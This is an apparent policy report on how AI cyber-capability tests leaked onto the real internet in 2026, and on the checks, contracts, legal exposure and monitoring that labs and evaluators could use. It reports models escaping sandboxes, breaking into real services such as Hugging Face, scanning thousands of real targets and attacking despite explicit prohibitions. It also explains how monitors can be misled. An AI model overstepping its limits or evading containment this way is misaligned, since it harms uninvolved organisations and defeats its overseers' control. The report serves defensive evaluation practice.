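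Standard tools make this easier. According to AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, which introduced a free tool of that name, teams often rewrote a lot of setup code for each new benchmark, which made results harder to reproduce. When two tests share a format, a reviewer can compare their settings line by line. But a common format doesn't make the settings safe. Frontier Security, for example, had built its environment with AISI's Inspect software.

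A fingerprint covers only what is in the files. If a network rule is set in a cloud provider's control panel, an administrator can change it without changing the fingerprint. The lab can also change the model behind the API without changing the evaluator's files. So the fingerprint can't replace the connection attempts at the start of each run.

Publishing the same record would also let readers see whether different settings explain a gap like the one between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores on Irregular's network simulations.

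### Checking invented names

If a model gets out of the test environment, an invented company name may lead it to a real business, as one used by Irregular did. A web search is a weak check, because a small company's site may barely appear in the results. Looking up the domain directly and searching the registration records will find even an obscure site.

Besides exact matches, the search should cover similar domain names, including likely misspellings, other endings such as .net or .org, and hyphenated forms. According to Irregular, a model in one case ended up on another site with a somewhat similar name, where it found credentials that someone had posted publicly. The search should also cover invented software packages, email addresses and network addresses, because coincidental matches seem to have led the agent in AISI's test to an unrelated project.

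Irregular recommends looking for new overlaps before each run. A script can check a fixed list of names in seconds, but a person still has to decide which near matches matter.

An evaluator can also avoid most of the problem by using a domain ending that internet standards reserve, such as .test or .example, which nobody can register for a public website. These endings look artificial, so the model may infer that it is in a test. Alternatively, the evaluator can register the invented domain itself. Nobody else can then take the name, and any visit to the site during a test is a sign that the network is open. Registration costs very little, but it doesn't prevent confusion with companies that have similar names.

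### Proving that the task can be solved

Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm that each challenge is "solvable in principle", because a broken or impossible task can lead a model to act outside the permitted scope. After its own incident, AISI promised to check that tasks are correctly specified and "solvable by the intended route".

AISI's stricter standard is better because a challenge may be solvable in principle by a method the designers never wanted, such as using a real outside service. To meet the standard, a person or a script has to carry out the intended solution from the machine where the model will start, with the same tools and permissions, and retrieve the flag.

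The evaluator should close the network before proving that a task is solvable. A task that worked while the network was open may depend on downloading a tool, which would make the task impossible once the network is closed.

A script with the solution built in can also miss a misleading prompt like AISI's, because it retrieves the flag without using the prompt. Someone who didn't design the task should read what the model will read and confirm that each step of the solution follows from that text or from something the model can find in the environment.

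The evaluator should also repeat the solution after the environment has been running as long as the longest planned run. This would reveal an automatic shutdown like the one in Irregular's environment. The check means waiting a day or more, but it takes little staff time and is needed only when the environment changes. Whoever supplies the harness, the evaluator or the lab, should also try the command that lets the model give up, which failed in the January incident.

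Some tests can't meet this standard. If a model has to look for unknown weaknesses in real software, nobody can prove beforehand that one exists. In those tests, it is even more important that the model has a working way to give up.

### Writing scope as an instruction

Anthropic now asks evaluators to state in every prompt which targets, actions and parts of the network are in and out of scope. It also asks them to phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

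If the network turns out to be open, the claim is false and gives the model a reason to explain away what it sees. The instruction still applies, because it doesn't depend on either organisation knowing whether the network is open.

A careful prompt for a capture-the-flag test would list the permitted addresses, forbid contact with any others, even those that appear to belong to the exercise, and tell the model to stop and report if it can't reach its target. Irregular would have needed only one more sentence to tell the model to contact only the internal addresses it had listed.

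Before the run, someone should compare the prompt with the recorded configuration. If nobody has tested a factual statement about the environment, the evaluator should test it or delete it. The checker should also confirm that the limits stay in the model's context throughout a long run, since some harnesses replace earlier text with a summary.

This check offers the weakest guarantee in this group because it depends on the model's cooperation, and Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit prohibition. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

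### Guidance published since August 2026

Anthropic published its practices for partners on 31 August and resumed outside hacking tests with those practices in place. AISI had paused its riskiest hacking tests. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that by 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

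NIST's AI centre, now called CAISI, published the US document in October with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document uses the US administration's term "super intelligence" for AI. The Australian guidance followed on 12 November. The table covers checks and controls to put in place before a run.

| Guidance | What it asks for | Who is responsible | Status |
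|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 31 August | No internet by default, verified before every evaluation; the tested model probes the sandbox; a solvable task; scope written as instructions | The outside evaluator; Anthropic follows the same practices in its own tests | Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to it |
| AISI, 1 October | Tighter control of internet access, which now needs a justification; a reassessment of tests and environments, with checks that tasks are solvable by the intended route | AISI | AISI's commitments for its own tests |
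| NIST, NSA and CISA, October | Network access limited to a strict list where possible, with necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway; clear instructions on scope; people and AI systems test the controls before use | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Voluntary |
| *Securing AI testing environments*, 12 November | An analysis of how agents could misuse tools, permissions or network access; limited permissions and short-lived credentials; a test of the emergency shutdown | Mainly senior leaders who authorise and govern tests, such as chief information security officers | Government guidance |

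Anthropic's practices would do the most to prevent another case like Irregular's, because they require someone to verify each time that the network is closed. But they don't cover invented names, even though an invented name that matched a real one contributed to the incident Anthropic at first considered its most serious. They also make the evaluator responsible for the check. That suits an evaluator that controls the network, but Anthropic can't tell from a commitment alone whether a partner on a tight deadline has run the check.

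The US practices apply to both labs and evaluators. Unless two organisations that share a test agree on who will test the network, both could adopt the practices and still each expect the other to do it. Frontier Security had a list of permitted sites, and its test also shows the weakness of such a list. The instruction to plan for agents that "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations" is more demanding and would be a good standard for reviewing each entry on the list.

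The Australian guidance is useful because it addresses the leaders who authorise a test, which makes someone with the power to delay the test responsible for asking for evidence. An engineer who finds an open connection two hours before a deadline may need that person's support.

In August, Irregular promised a white paper on secure hacking tests, and OpenAI said it looked forward to taking part. The Record noted that Irregular gave no publication date, and the paper doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. That is a pity, because Irregular knows more than anyone about how its own setup failed and had said the paper would address standards for internet access.

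None of the four documents is a law. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI said it wants to help establish shared practices that could later inform formal technical standards, and that it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

### What a clean result leaves open

A successful check shows only that the routes somebody tried were closed at the time. The sandbox may still have a route that nobody thought to test or a flaw that nobody knows about. In OpenAI's July incident, according to Anthropic, the models used an unknown vulnerability to escape from a sealed sandbox. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they then broke into Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI hasn't named. Trying to contact an outside server from that sandbox might have revealed no problem, because the opening didn't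 exist until the models created it.

Anthropic asks evaluators to have the tested model attack the sandbox before the evaluation starts, to look for such flaws. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the one under attack. The ordinary connection attempts should come first, because telling a model to escape an environment that is accidentally open could cause the incident the check is meant to prevent. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise advise using AI systems for this work only where actions beyond the permitted scope could not harm critical systems.

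A few escape attempts by the model are weak evidence that a test environment is secure. If a model finds a flaw in one run out of 1,000, 20 trial runs have only a 2% chance of revealing it, but an evaluation of 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of triggering it. A model told to escape should find flaws more often than one working on something else, so the real difference is probably smaller. It still supports Anthropic's advice to test at length when an evaluation will involve hundreds or thousands of runs.

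OpenAI has done this on a large scale. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) describes how the company moved its training and testing to offline environments and used its strongest models to attack the boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. An outside evaluator with much less computing power would probably have found fewer of these flaws. Labs could help by sharing the flaws they find, or by giving evaluators an environment already tested this way.

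EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. That seems right, so monitoring during the run is also necessary. But Anthropic's review of its recent internal tests suggests that simpler faults remain common. In tests that used its sandbox tools, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something it shouldn't, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise of outside systems, and an ordinary check can catch faults of this kind.

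Checks also can't correct a bad decision. On 7 July, three weeks before its incident, AISI published an account of using frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Such a search could not have prevented the incident, because the open connection was intentional. A check compares the environment with what people intended, so someone also has to ask whether that intention still makes sense.

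### Applying the checks to Irregular's tests

Catching the known faults in Irregular's tests would have required different checks. The table assumes that the internet connection was already open when each run began, which neither company has confirmed.

| Fault | Check that would probably have caught it | How the check could still have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own machine could reach the internet | Connection attempts from that machine | Someone changed the network after the check |
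| Machines under attack could reach the internet | Connection attempts from every machine | The checker tried only the model's machine |
| The prompt falsely ruled out internet access | Comparing the prompt with the results of the connection attempts | Nobody had made the attempts |
| The invented name matched a real domain | Direct lookup of the name and close variants, repeated before each run | The owner registered the domain after the last lookup |
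| The prompt set no limit on where to look | Comparing the prompt with the list of permitted addresses | The reviewer could have added a limit that the model then ignored |
| The target shut down after 24 hours | Repeating the intended solution at the end of a full-length rehearsal | The rehearsal was too short |
| The command for giving up failed | Trying the command before the run | The fault appeared only under certain conditions |
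| A model accidentally made its own target unreachable | None of these checks | The fault didn't exist until the model caused it |

Attempting connections from every machine would have been more useful than all the other checks combined. If the connection was open at the start, these attempts would probably have stopped the January test before it began, and nobody would have had to discover the later faults by running into them. They would also have been among the quickest checks, since a script can make them in minutes.

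The name check would have helped only in the cases involving the matching domain, and perhaps only if someone had repeated it before each run.

The fix for the model that cut itself off from its target was a rule that ends the run when the target stops responding. An evaluator can test that rule beforehand by switching the target off and seeing whether the run ends.

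## What should the agreement between lab and evaluator settle?

By checking the test environment, the evaluator learns whether the network is closed. The lab learns this only if somebody sends it the result, and it won't notice a missing result unless it was expecting one. A short written record for each test, agreed before the first run, can deal with both problems. The record also matters if a model gets into somebody else's systems and the two organisations have to explain who was relying on whom.

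### What to write down

The record should list the operating assumptions that would make the test dangerous, or its results wrong, if they turned out to be false. For each one, it should state:

- who guarantees it, ideally a named person at the organisation that controls the thing in question
- what evidence shows that it holds
- when somebody last checked it
- who may change it, and whom they must tell first.

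The agreement should list duties and require evidence that they were carried out. A promise by the evaluator to isolate the environment from the internet helps the lab decide whom to blame afterwards, but it doesn't show before the test whether the network is closed. If the agreement also requires evidence, a skipped check can be noticed because its evidence will be missing.

The evidence should be hard to produce without doing the work. A signed statement that the network is closed takes a few seconds to write, and a rushed engineer may sign it in good faith. A log from the lab's own server, showing that a control machine reached it and the test machines didn't, is much better because the lab can see the result directly.

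The record also has to list who on each side can stop the test during each hour it runs, and how each of them would do so. Either side should be able to stop the test alone, but restarting it should require both. An evaluator may hesitate to halt a test if doing so means losing its fee or missing its deadline, especially on a schedule as tight as Irregular's. The contract should therefore extend the deadline by the length of any halt, including false alarms.

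All this should fit on about one page. A lab and an evaluator could easily list a hundred assumptions, but then people would probably stop reading them.

### A constructed example

The record below is invented, including every name, number and time in it. The scenario is loosely based on Irregular's test with the malicious employee. The lab supplies the model and the prompt, and the evaluator supplies the harness and the network. They plan 400 runs of up to 30 hours each, starting on Tuesday at 09:00. The evaluator sends this draft on Monday at noon:

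| Operating assumption | Who guarantees it | Evidence | Last checked | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment is sandboxed | Evaluator's network lead | Approved network diagram | Three weeks ago | Network lead |
| The model is checkpoint 7, with cyber classifiers off and safety training intact | Lab's release lead | Extract from the lab's deployment log | Monday 10:00 | Release lead, after telling the evaluator |
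| The prompt is correct: it lists 12 permitted addresses and says there is no internet access | Lab's test lead | Addresses match the evaluator's list | Monday 11:00 | Lab's test lead, with the evaluator's agreement |
| The invented company name leads to no real business | Evaluator's scenario designer | Evaluator owns the domain; 60 similar names have no live site | Monday 08:00 | Nobody until the test ends |
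| The task stays solvable for a whole run | Evaluator's scenario designer | A script retrieved the flag by the intended route after 32 hours | Sunday 16:00 | Scenario designer; any change to the machines or network cancels this entry |
| The model can give up | Evaluator's harness engineer | The command ended a trial run | Monday 09:30 | Harness engineer, after a new trial |
| Both sides keep full records for 12 months | Lab's test lead for model messages; evaluator's test lead for network logs | Each retrieved its records of a trial run | Monday 11:15 | Neither side alone |
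| Either side can stop the test alone | Duty engineers at both organisations | Evaluator shut down the machines; lab cut the connection to the model | Monday 11:30 | Nobody; restarting takes both |

The problems in the first row are easy to miss because it has an owner, some evidence and a date. "Sandboxed" has more than one meaning, and a diagram shows only what somebody planned to build.

At 13:00 the two test leads go through the record by phone. The lab's lead restates each entry in her own words, because reading it aloud would show little about whether she understood it. For the first entry she says, "So nothing the model can touch has a route to the internet." The evaluator's lead says that isn't right. The sandbox keeps the model away from the evaluator's other systems, but the test machines can go online because the model may need to download tools. She replies that her prompt tells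 the model they can't. He had seen the prompt but had compared only the addresses.

They agree to close the network, give the model a local copy of the tools, and replace the sentence about internet access with an instruction not to use the internet. The first row now reads:

| Operating assumption | Who guarantees it | Evidence | Last checked | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine the model can use or attack can reach the internet | Evaluator's network lead | Every machine failed to reach the lab's server and a control machine succeeded; the lab confirmed both in its own log | Monday 16:00 | Network lead, with the lab's written agreement and a new check |

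Closing the network also invalidates the entry about solving the task, because the script succeeded while the network was open. The evaluator has to repeat the 32-hour rehearsal, which ends at midnight on Tuesday, so the first run moves to Wednesday morning. A day is a third to a half of Irregular's usual turnaround. Somebody will be tempted to skip the rehearsal, so the two sides should agree in advance what happens to the deadline if they find a fault.

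The read-back worked here because one of the two people knew the truth. If both had been mistaken, the evidence column would have given them another chance to catch the error. The lab's lead could still have asked what happened the last time a machine tried to get out, and learned that nobody had tried. The hospital evidence for read-back on its own is limited, which is another reason not to rely only on the phone call.

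### What companies have promised

Irregular's plan comes closest to a record of this kind. In August, Irregular promised to document each challenge's setup and assumptions, agree on them with its customers, and review its evaluations before each run. It also wants both sides to set up a framework in advance for sharing transcripts. But Irregular doesn't say in its post who would guarantee each assumption or whether customers would receive proof.

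OpenAI has a longer list of topics to review with its testers, including isolation, credential handling, monitoring and stop conditions. The two sides would still have to agree on the terms. For example, a stop condition settles when a test has to end, but not who may end it.

The practices that Anthropic asks its partners to adopt are more specific. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope, but it is unclear who decides if the two disagree. A handoff record should name that person, because AISI and the labs left the question of internet access unexamined in July when they shared the decision and no one was responsible for it.

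### Standards for access and independence

The published standards mostly address a different worry, that a lab might control its evaluators or keep them from seeing enough. The best known come from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the Forum in *Governance* as a network of third-party evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025, more than seven months before the first disclosures about escaped models.

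In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum followed this with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Its signatories want evaluators inside the labs to have editorial control, access equal to that of highly privileged employees, and protection from retaliation, including lawsuits. Labs could redact findings only for a limited time and for a few stated reasons. The conditions don't mention containment, so a lab could meet all of them and still send a model into an open network.

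Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 fails even at securing independence. Its checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the lab or a direct competitor, so someone discussing a job with the lab can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman says this happened in METR's assessment of Anthropic, citing METR's disclosures. Journals often ask about ties from the previous few years as well.

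A containment checklist can fail in the same way. An evaluator whose machines are online can honestly answer yes to "Is the environment sandboxed?" Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer, but the answers are only as reliable as the wording, and the person who wrote the question isn't there to explain it.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, another evaluator, proposes that assessments start from a lab's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Apollo means this for claims about models that covertly work against their developers, but the method could also help test a claim such as "no machine can reach the internet."

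| Document | What it covers on containment | What it covers on access and independence |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's plan, August 2026 | Written setup and assumptions; review before each run | Terms for sharing transcripts |
| OpenAI's list, August 2026 | Isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions, as topics to review | Requests for internet access or lowered safeguards |
| Anthropic's practices, August 2026 | Detailed rules for the sandbox, prompt and monitoring | Little; independence is not their purpose |
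| AEF-1, December 2025 | Not its main purpose | Control of the evaluator and conflicts of interest |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter, September 2026 | Nothing | Detailed conditions on both |
| Apollo Research's principles, September 2026 | Not their main purpose | Access, resources and public reporting |

Official and industry documents have similar priorities. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* concerns evaluators' qualifications and independence. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, presents outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and bring in expertise. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is meant to strengthen the science of measurement. It comes from the International Network for Advanced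 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union.

This emphasis made sense when the main danger of an outside test seemed to be a biased or shallow result, but it is less adequate now that a test can harm uninvolved people. A lab and an evaluator could fairly easily attach a handoff record to an agreement based on AEF-1, since the two cover mostly different things.

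### Computer-misuse law

If a model breaks into a company with no ties to the lab or the evaluator, in the United States that company would probably look first at the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Victims can also sue under the act. But the access must be intentional, and the people involved in Irregular's tests meant to attack simulated machines. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish wrote in *AI Gone Rogue* (August 2026) that no court had yet addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

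The three lawyers think recklessness may be enough, because a company that disables a model's safeguards and keeps it connected to outside networks could be consciously disregarding a known risk. The wording they quote makes this harder to establish, because it covers somebody who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then "recklessly causes damage". The access must be intentional even if the damage is only reckless.

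They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld a conviction over a self-copying program that spread and did damage without further direction. That precedent is of limited help because Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, while the labs believed that theirs would reach only simulated ones.

The recklessness theory fits a test like AISI's better, since AISI knew the network was open and the classifiers were off. But AISI found no resulting harm. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) is right to warn against treating the summer's incidents as one failure, because different controls failed at different points, and legal exposure probably differs accordingly.

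What people knew beforehand will matter more in future cases, now that every lab has had a public warning. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) says courts can treat wilful blindness, meaning a conscious effort to avoid confirming the facts, as knowledge. An engineer who forgets to ask about the network isn't wilfully blind, but a manager who tells the engineer not to ask might be. The firm adds that ignored warnings and disabled safety controls could also count against an operator.

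Even if somebody had the necessary intent, it isn't obvious which organisation "accessed" the victim's computer. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered Amazon's claim against Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on Amazon for users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court therefore lifted a preliminary injunction that Alston & Bird had treated as instructive five days earlier.

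WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) stresses that the ruling, which might seem to favor labs, depended on how the tool worked. It advises companies to avoid direct connections between their systems and other people's websites. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court distinguished an older case in which a platform had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

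When an evaluator hosts a test, the lab's computers return text and the evaluator's machines send the traffic. The court's reasoning could therefore protect the lab and expose the evaluator. But Perplexity's agent was acting for a customer, which a test doesn't have, and the lab may have written the prompt that gave the model its target. No court seems to have decided how the ruling applies when two organisations run a model together.

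British law may leave a bigger gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access. It is less clear what offence, if any, covers someone who carelessly releases a system that then breaks in by itself.

### Negligence and contract

The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that civil claims over the intrusion would most likely rest on negligence. The victim would have to show that a company failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm, but not that anyone intended the intrusion. The victim could sue both the lab and the evaluator, which could then bring claims against each other.

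A California law, Assembly Bill 316, prevents defendants from escaping liability by blaming the AI system, but they can still argue that someone else shares the responsibility. In a case like Irregular's, the lab could point to the open network and the evaluator could point to the false statement in the prompt, both with some merit.

The handoff record would then become evidence. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision, because this can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. The same record could hurt a company that left the "last checked" column blank and started the test anyway. Writing less down for that reason, as some lawyers may prefer, seems short-sighted. A company with no record would struggle to show that it had been careful, and someone who noticed the blank column might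 have stopped the test.

Victims have a harder time getting evidence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the party that caused the harm held the main records and reviewed them only after an unrelated event. In its analysis of all three summer disclosures, the firm suggests testing whether a company could reconstruct an agent's instructions, configuration and outside contacts from records alone, and which of those records would survive for 90 days. Ninety days may be too short for AI tests, since the earliest of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July dated from April. The constructed record therefore specifies 12 months.

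Most victims can do little under contract law because they have no contract with either organisation, but online platforms are an exception. Lowenstein Sandler thinks breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate legal claim in AISI's case, since GitHub reportedly confirmed that the agent had violated its terms. But a court might have to decide who agreed to those terms when a model opened the account.

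### What an indemnity can shift

The lab and the evaluator can agree on who ends up paying if someone is harmed, but they can't settle the victim's rights between themselves. They usually assign the costs through an *indemnity*, a promise by one party to cover certain losses of the other, which can include damages, legal fees and the cost of an investigation.

An indemnity is worth only as much as the party giving it can pay. Suppose a court orders the lab to pay a victim 5 million. The evaluator has promised to cover the whole sum but can raise only 1 million from its insurance and savings, so the lab must pay the other 4 million. Many evaluators are small compared with the labs, so even a generous indemnity may protect a lab less than it expects.

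An indemnity also doesn't stop the victim from suing the lab, and it can't transfer guilt for a crime. Courts may refuse to enforce one that covers deliberate wrongdoing. An indemnity doesn't repair the victim's systems or restore the reputation of the lab or the evaluator.

Who bears the loss also affects who takes care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to find risks before somebody gets hurt. That works best if the party that pays can also see the problem. The simplest way to arrange this is to base the indemnity on the handoff record, so that the evaluator covers losses from an open network it had guaranteed was closed, and the lab covers losses from supplying the wrong model or a false prompt. If both kinds of fault contribute, as they did in Irregular's tests, the contract needs a rule for dividing the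 loss, or someone to decide.

The indemnity could threaten the evaluator's independence, because a lab that could bankrupt its evaluator with a single claim would have considerable influence over what the evaluator publishes. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter is meant to prevent this kind of pressure. Capping the indemnity at the evaluator's insurance coverage would reduce the lab's influence. The indemnity should also cover only failures of containment and configuration, never losses the lab suffers from the evaluator reporting unwelcome findings.

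## Who should watch the runs, and who must be told when something goes wrong?

Anthropic did not find its January incident until August. Once companies knew about the summer's incidents, they told each other within days. So most of the delay came from not noticing that anything was wrong, and each company could see only part of the evidence.

### Why nobody noticed

When an evaluator hosts a test, it usually holds the network logs and the lab holds the transcripts. The work in July seems to have followed that split, with Anthropic searching transcripts and Irregular reviewing its logs. A transcript alone can look like an ordinary exercise, so somebody needed to compare the two records, but neither company seems to have had that job.

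Ordinary security alarms were little help because a machine trying to break into others is a clear sign of trouble on an office network, but in a hacking test it may be doing what the evaluator asked. Irregular says existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag most of the legitimate activity in its tests. The rare real incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a run, so anyone who read only the opening of each transcript would have missed most of them.

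This explains why it is hard to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one. It is a weaker excuse when the network is supposed to be closed, because any outside traffic other than messages to the model's API is then a fault. A simple alarm based on where the traffic went could have caught it. The alarm would have had plenty to detect, since Anthropic reported that its internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets after losing its own. But whoever set the alarm would have had to know that the labs expected a closed network. If Irregular's engineers thought internet access was normal in these tests, outside traffic would have looked normal to them too.

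AISI's July test was harder to monitor because the models had permission to go online, so an alarm for all outside traffic would have gone off constantly.

### What a later review can find

Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its transcripts. Its first search found six bad runs among 141,006. If a reviewer had picked a share *p* of those transcripts at random, each bad run would have had a 1 − *p* chance of being left out. The chance that the sample would include at least one of the six is therefore about 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶.

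| Share of transcripts in the sample | Number of transcripts | Chance of including at least one bad run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% |
| 39% | About 55,400 | 95% |

Finding one bad run would have been enough to prompt a wider search, but sampling is a poor way to find every victim. Even the 39% sample had only about a 13% chance of including a run from each of the three incidents.

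The table assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad transcript, which is optimistic when the model describes a real company as part of the exercise. If the reviewer recognises only half, the 10% sample has a 26% chance of success, and reaching 95% requires reading 79% of all transcripts. A reviewer could improve on random sampling by starting with the late stages of long runs. But no sampling method would have found the January run, because it wasn't among the 141,006.

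Reading 55,400 transcripts at half an hour each would also take one person about 14 years of full-time work. Anthropic's second search relied heavily on AI, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described it as a forensic exercise of almost unmatched scale. Few outside evaluators could afford to repeat it.

A fault in the environment is much easier to find because it usually affects many runs. If the connection was open in every run of a test, one attempt to connect from the right machine would have revealed it. If the evaluator built fresh machines for each run and the setup sometimes went wrong, the connection might have been open in only one run in ten. Trying to connect in 29 randomly chosen runs would still have a 95% chance of finding it.

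Reviewers still need the transcripts to learn what a model did with an open connection and whom it harmed. But a lab that relies on transcripts to discover the open connection could miss it, because the connection may be open in every run while the model rarely uses it.

### Monitoring during a run

A review after the test can't stop an attack, so Anthropic and AISI have both turned to monitoring tests as they run. Anthropic promised in July to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts. AISI promised monitoring that could flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happened, and reported on 1 October that it had introduced this.

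One advanced AI agent usually monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that labs relied almost entirely on AI systems for this work because there was so much data. Johnson also reports that US agencies cautioned against relying on AI monitors alone in their October guidance.

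To judge whether an action is out of scope, a monitor needs a list of the permitted targets and a statement of whether the network is meant to be open. This information should come from the tested configuration, because the prompt may be wrong. Anthropic's prompt would have given a monitor the same false information it gave the models. The model's own account of what it is doing can also mislead a monitor, as Anthropic found when it tried its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor should receive some evidence that the model can't write, such as the destinations of the model's traffic.

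A monitor's authority to stop runs should depend partly on how often it is wrong. Suppose it catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. Across Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would raise about 1,410 false alarms and catch five or six real incidents, so about one alarm in 250 would be real. An engineer who had to investigate every alarm would soon stop taking them seriously.

A better rule for a closed test than ending every flagged run is to pause a run automatically if any traffic goes to an unlisted address, and to send more ambiguous behaviour to a person. Pausing preserves the state of the machines for investigators. Ending every flagged run automatically would save the engineer's time and lose only about 1% of the runs, but the monitor might flag a model most often when it was trying unusual approaches, so the remaining runs could understate its ability.

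NIST, NSA and CISA recommend deciding in advance how to respond to each kind of event and building the means to enforce that response automatically. According to Johnson, they also want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause and restart runs. That makes sense for a restart, but an engineer who sees a model attacking a real company shouldn't have to find an executive before pausing the run.

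The alarm has to reach somebody who can act on it. At AISI, the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the security alert. When a lab and an evaluator share a test, the alarm should go to the duty engineers at both organisations at once, because the evaluator can shut down its machines but only the lab can check whether the same model is running in other outside tests.

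The lab and the evaluator can rehearse notifying each other of an incident by having a harmless script contact the lab's own server during a trial run and timing how long the engineers take to call each other. The US agencies recommend drills of this general kind. A drill also shows whether the monitor works.

AISI reported in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, so monitors that depend on a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Network alarms don't depend on those properties, which is another reason to have both.

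### Who learned what, and when

The companies' posts give enough dates to reconstruct most of the sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July, a Thursday | Anthropic begins its review, sees signs of internet access and stops all its hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations, one of which it has still not reached by 30 July |
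| 28 July | AISI detects its own incident and stops the runs |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about the incident involving OpenAI's models |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three incidents publicly |
| 3 August | AISI tells OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions |
| 4 August | AISI and OpenAI publish their accounts |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its case |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its post |
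| 18 September | Google confirms its case |

Anthropic notified Irregular three days after identifying the incidents. That is quick for a corporate disclosure, but Irregular can complete a round of testing in that time. Another lab's model could have gone through the same environment over the weekend, though nothing published suggests that one did. Anthropic had enough evidence on Thursday to stop its own tests, so it probably had enough to tell Irregular that the network might be open. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic also paused outside hacking tests of its pre-release models, but neither step could protect anyone from the models of Irregular's other customers.

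Irregular then took two days to tell OpenAI, which seems reasonable if it first had to search its logs for OpenAI's runs. AISI took six days. It had already contained the activity and was reviewing all 122 runs, so it may have wanted a complete account first. But other evaluators might have been testing GPT-5.6 Sol with an open network and no classifiers, and OpenAI was in the best position to warn them. An incomplete report to OpenAI on 28 July would have served that purpose better than a complete one on 3 August.

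Two organisations can easily fail to give victims the complete account they need. Models from several labs attacked the same real domain, and each lab could describe only what its own model had done. Only Irregular could combine those accounts. OpenAI and Irregular both say the affected parties received notice, but neither says who sent it. An agreement should name one organisation to contact each victim and require the other to supply what it knows.

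GitHub helped AISI remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted.

### Warnings among customers of one evaluator

The labs' agreements with Irregular presumably include confidentiality terms, since the tests involve unreleased models. These terms probably did little to prolong the incidents before late July, because the labs don't seem to have known about the open connection and so had no warning to pass on. The terms also didn't stop Irregular from telling OpenAI about other labs' incidents.

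Confidentiality had a clearer effect on what the public learned. Irregular wrote that it had waited to publish its August post until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. Yet Google didn't confirm its case until five weeks after the post. Irregular may not have known about Google's incidents at the time, or it may have used "relevant" narrowly. Either way, anyone who took the post as a complete list of the affected labs would have been wrong.

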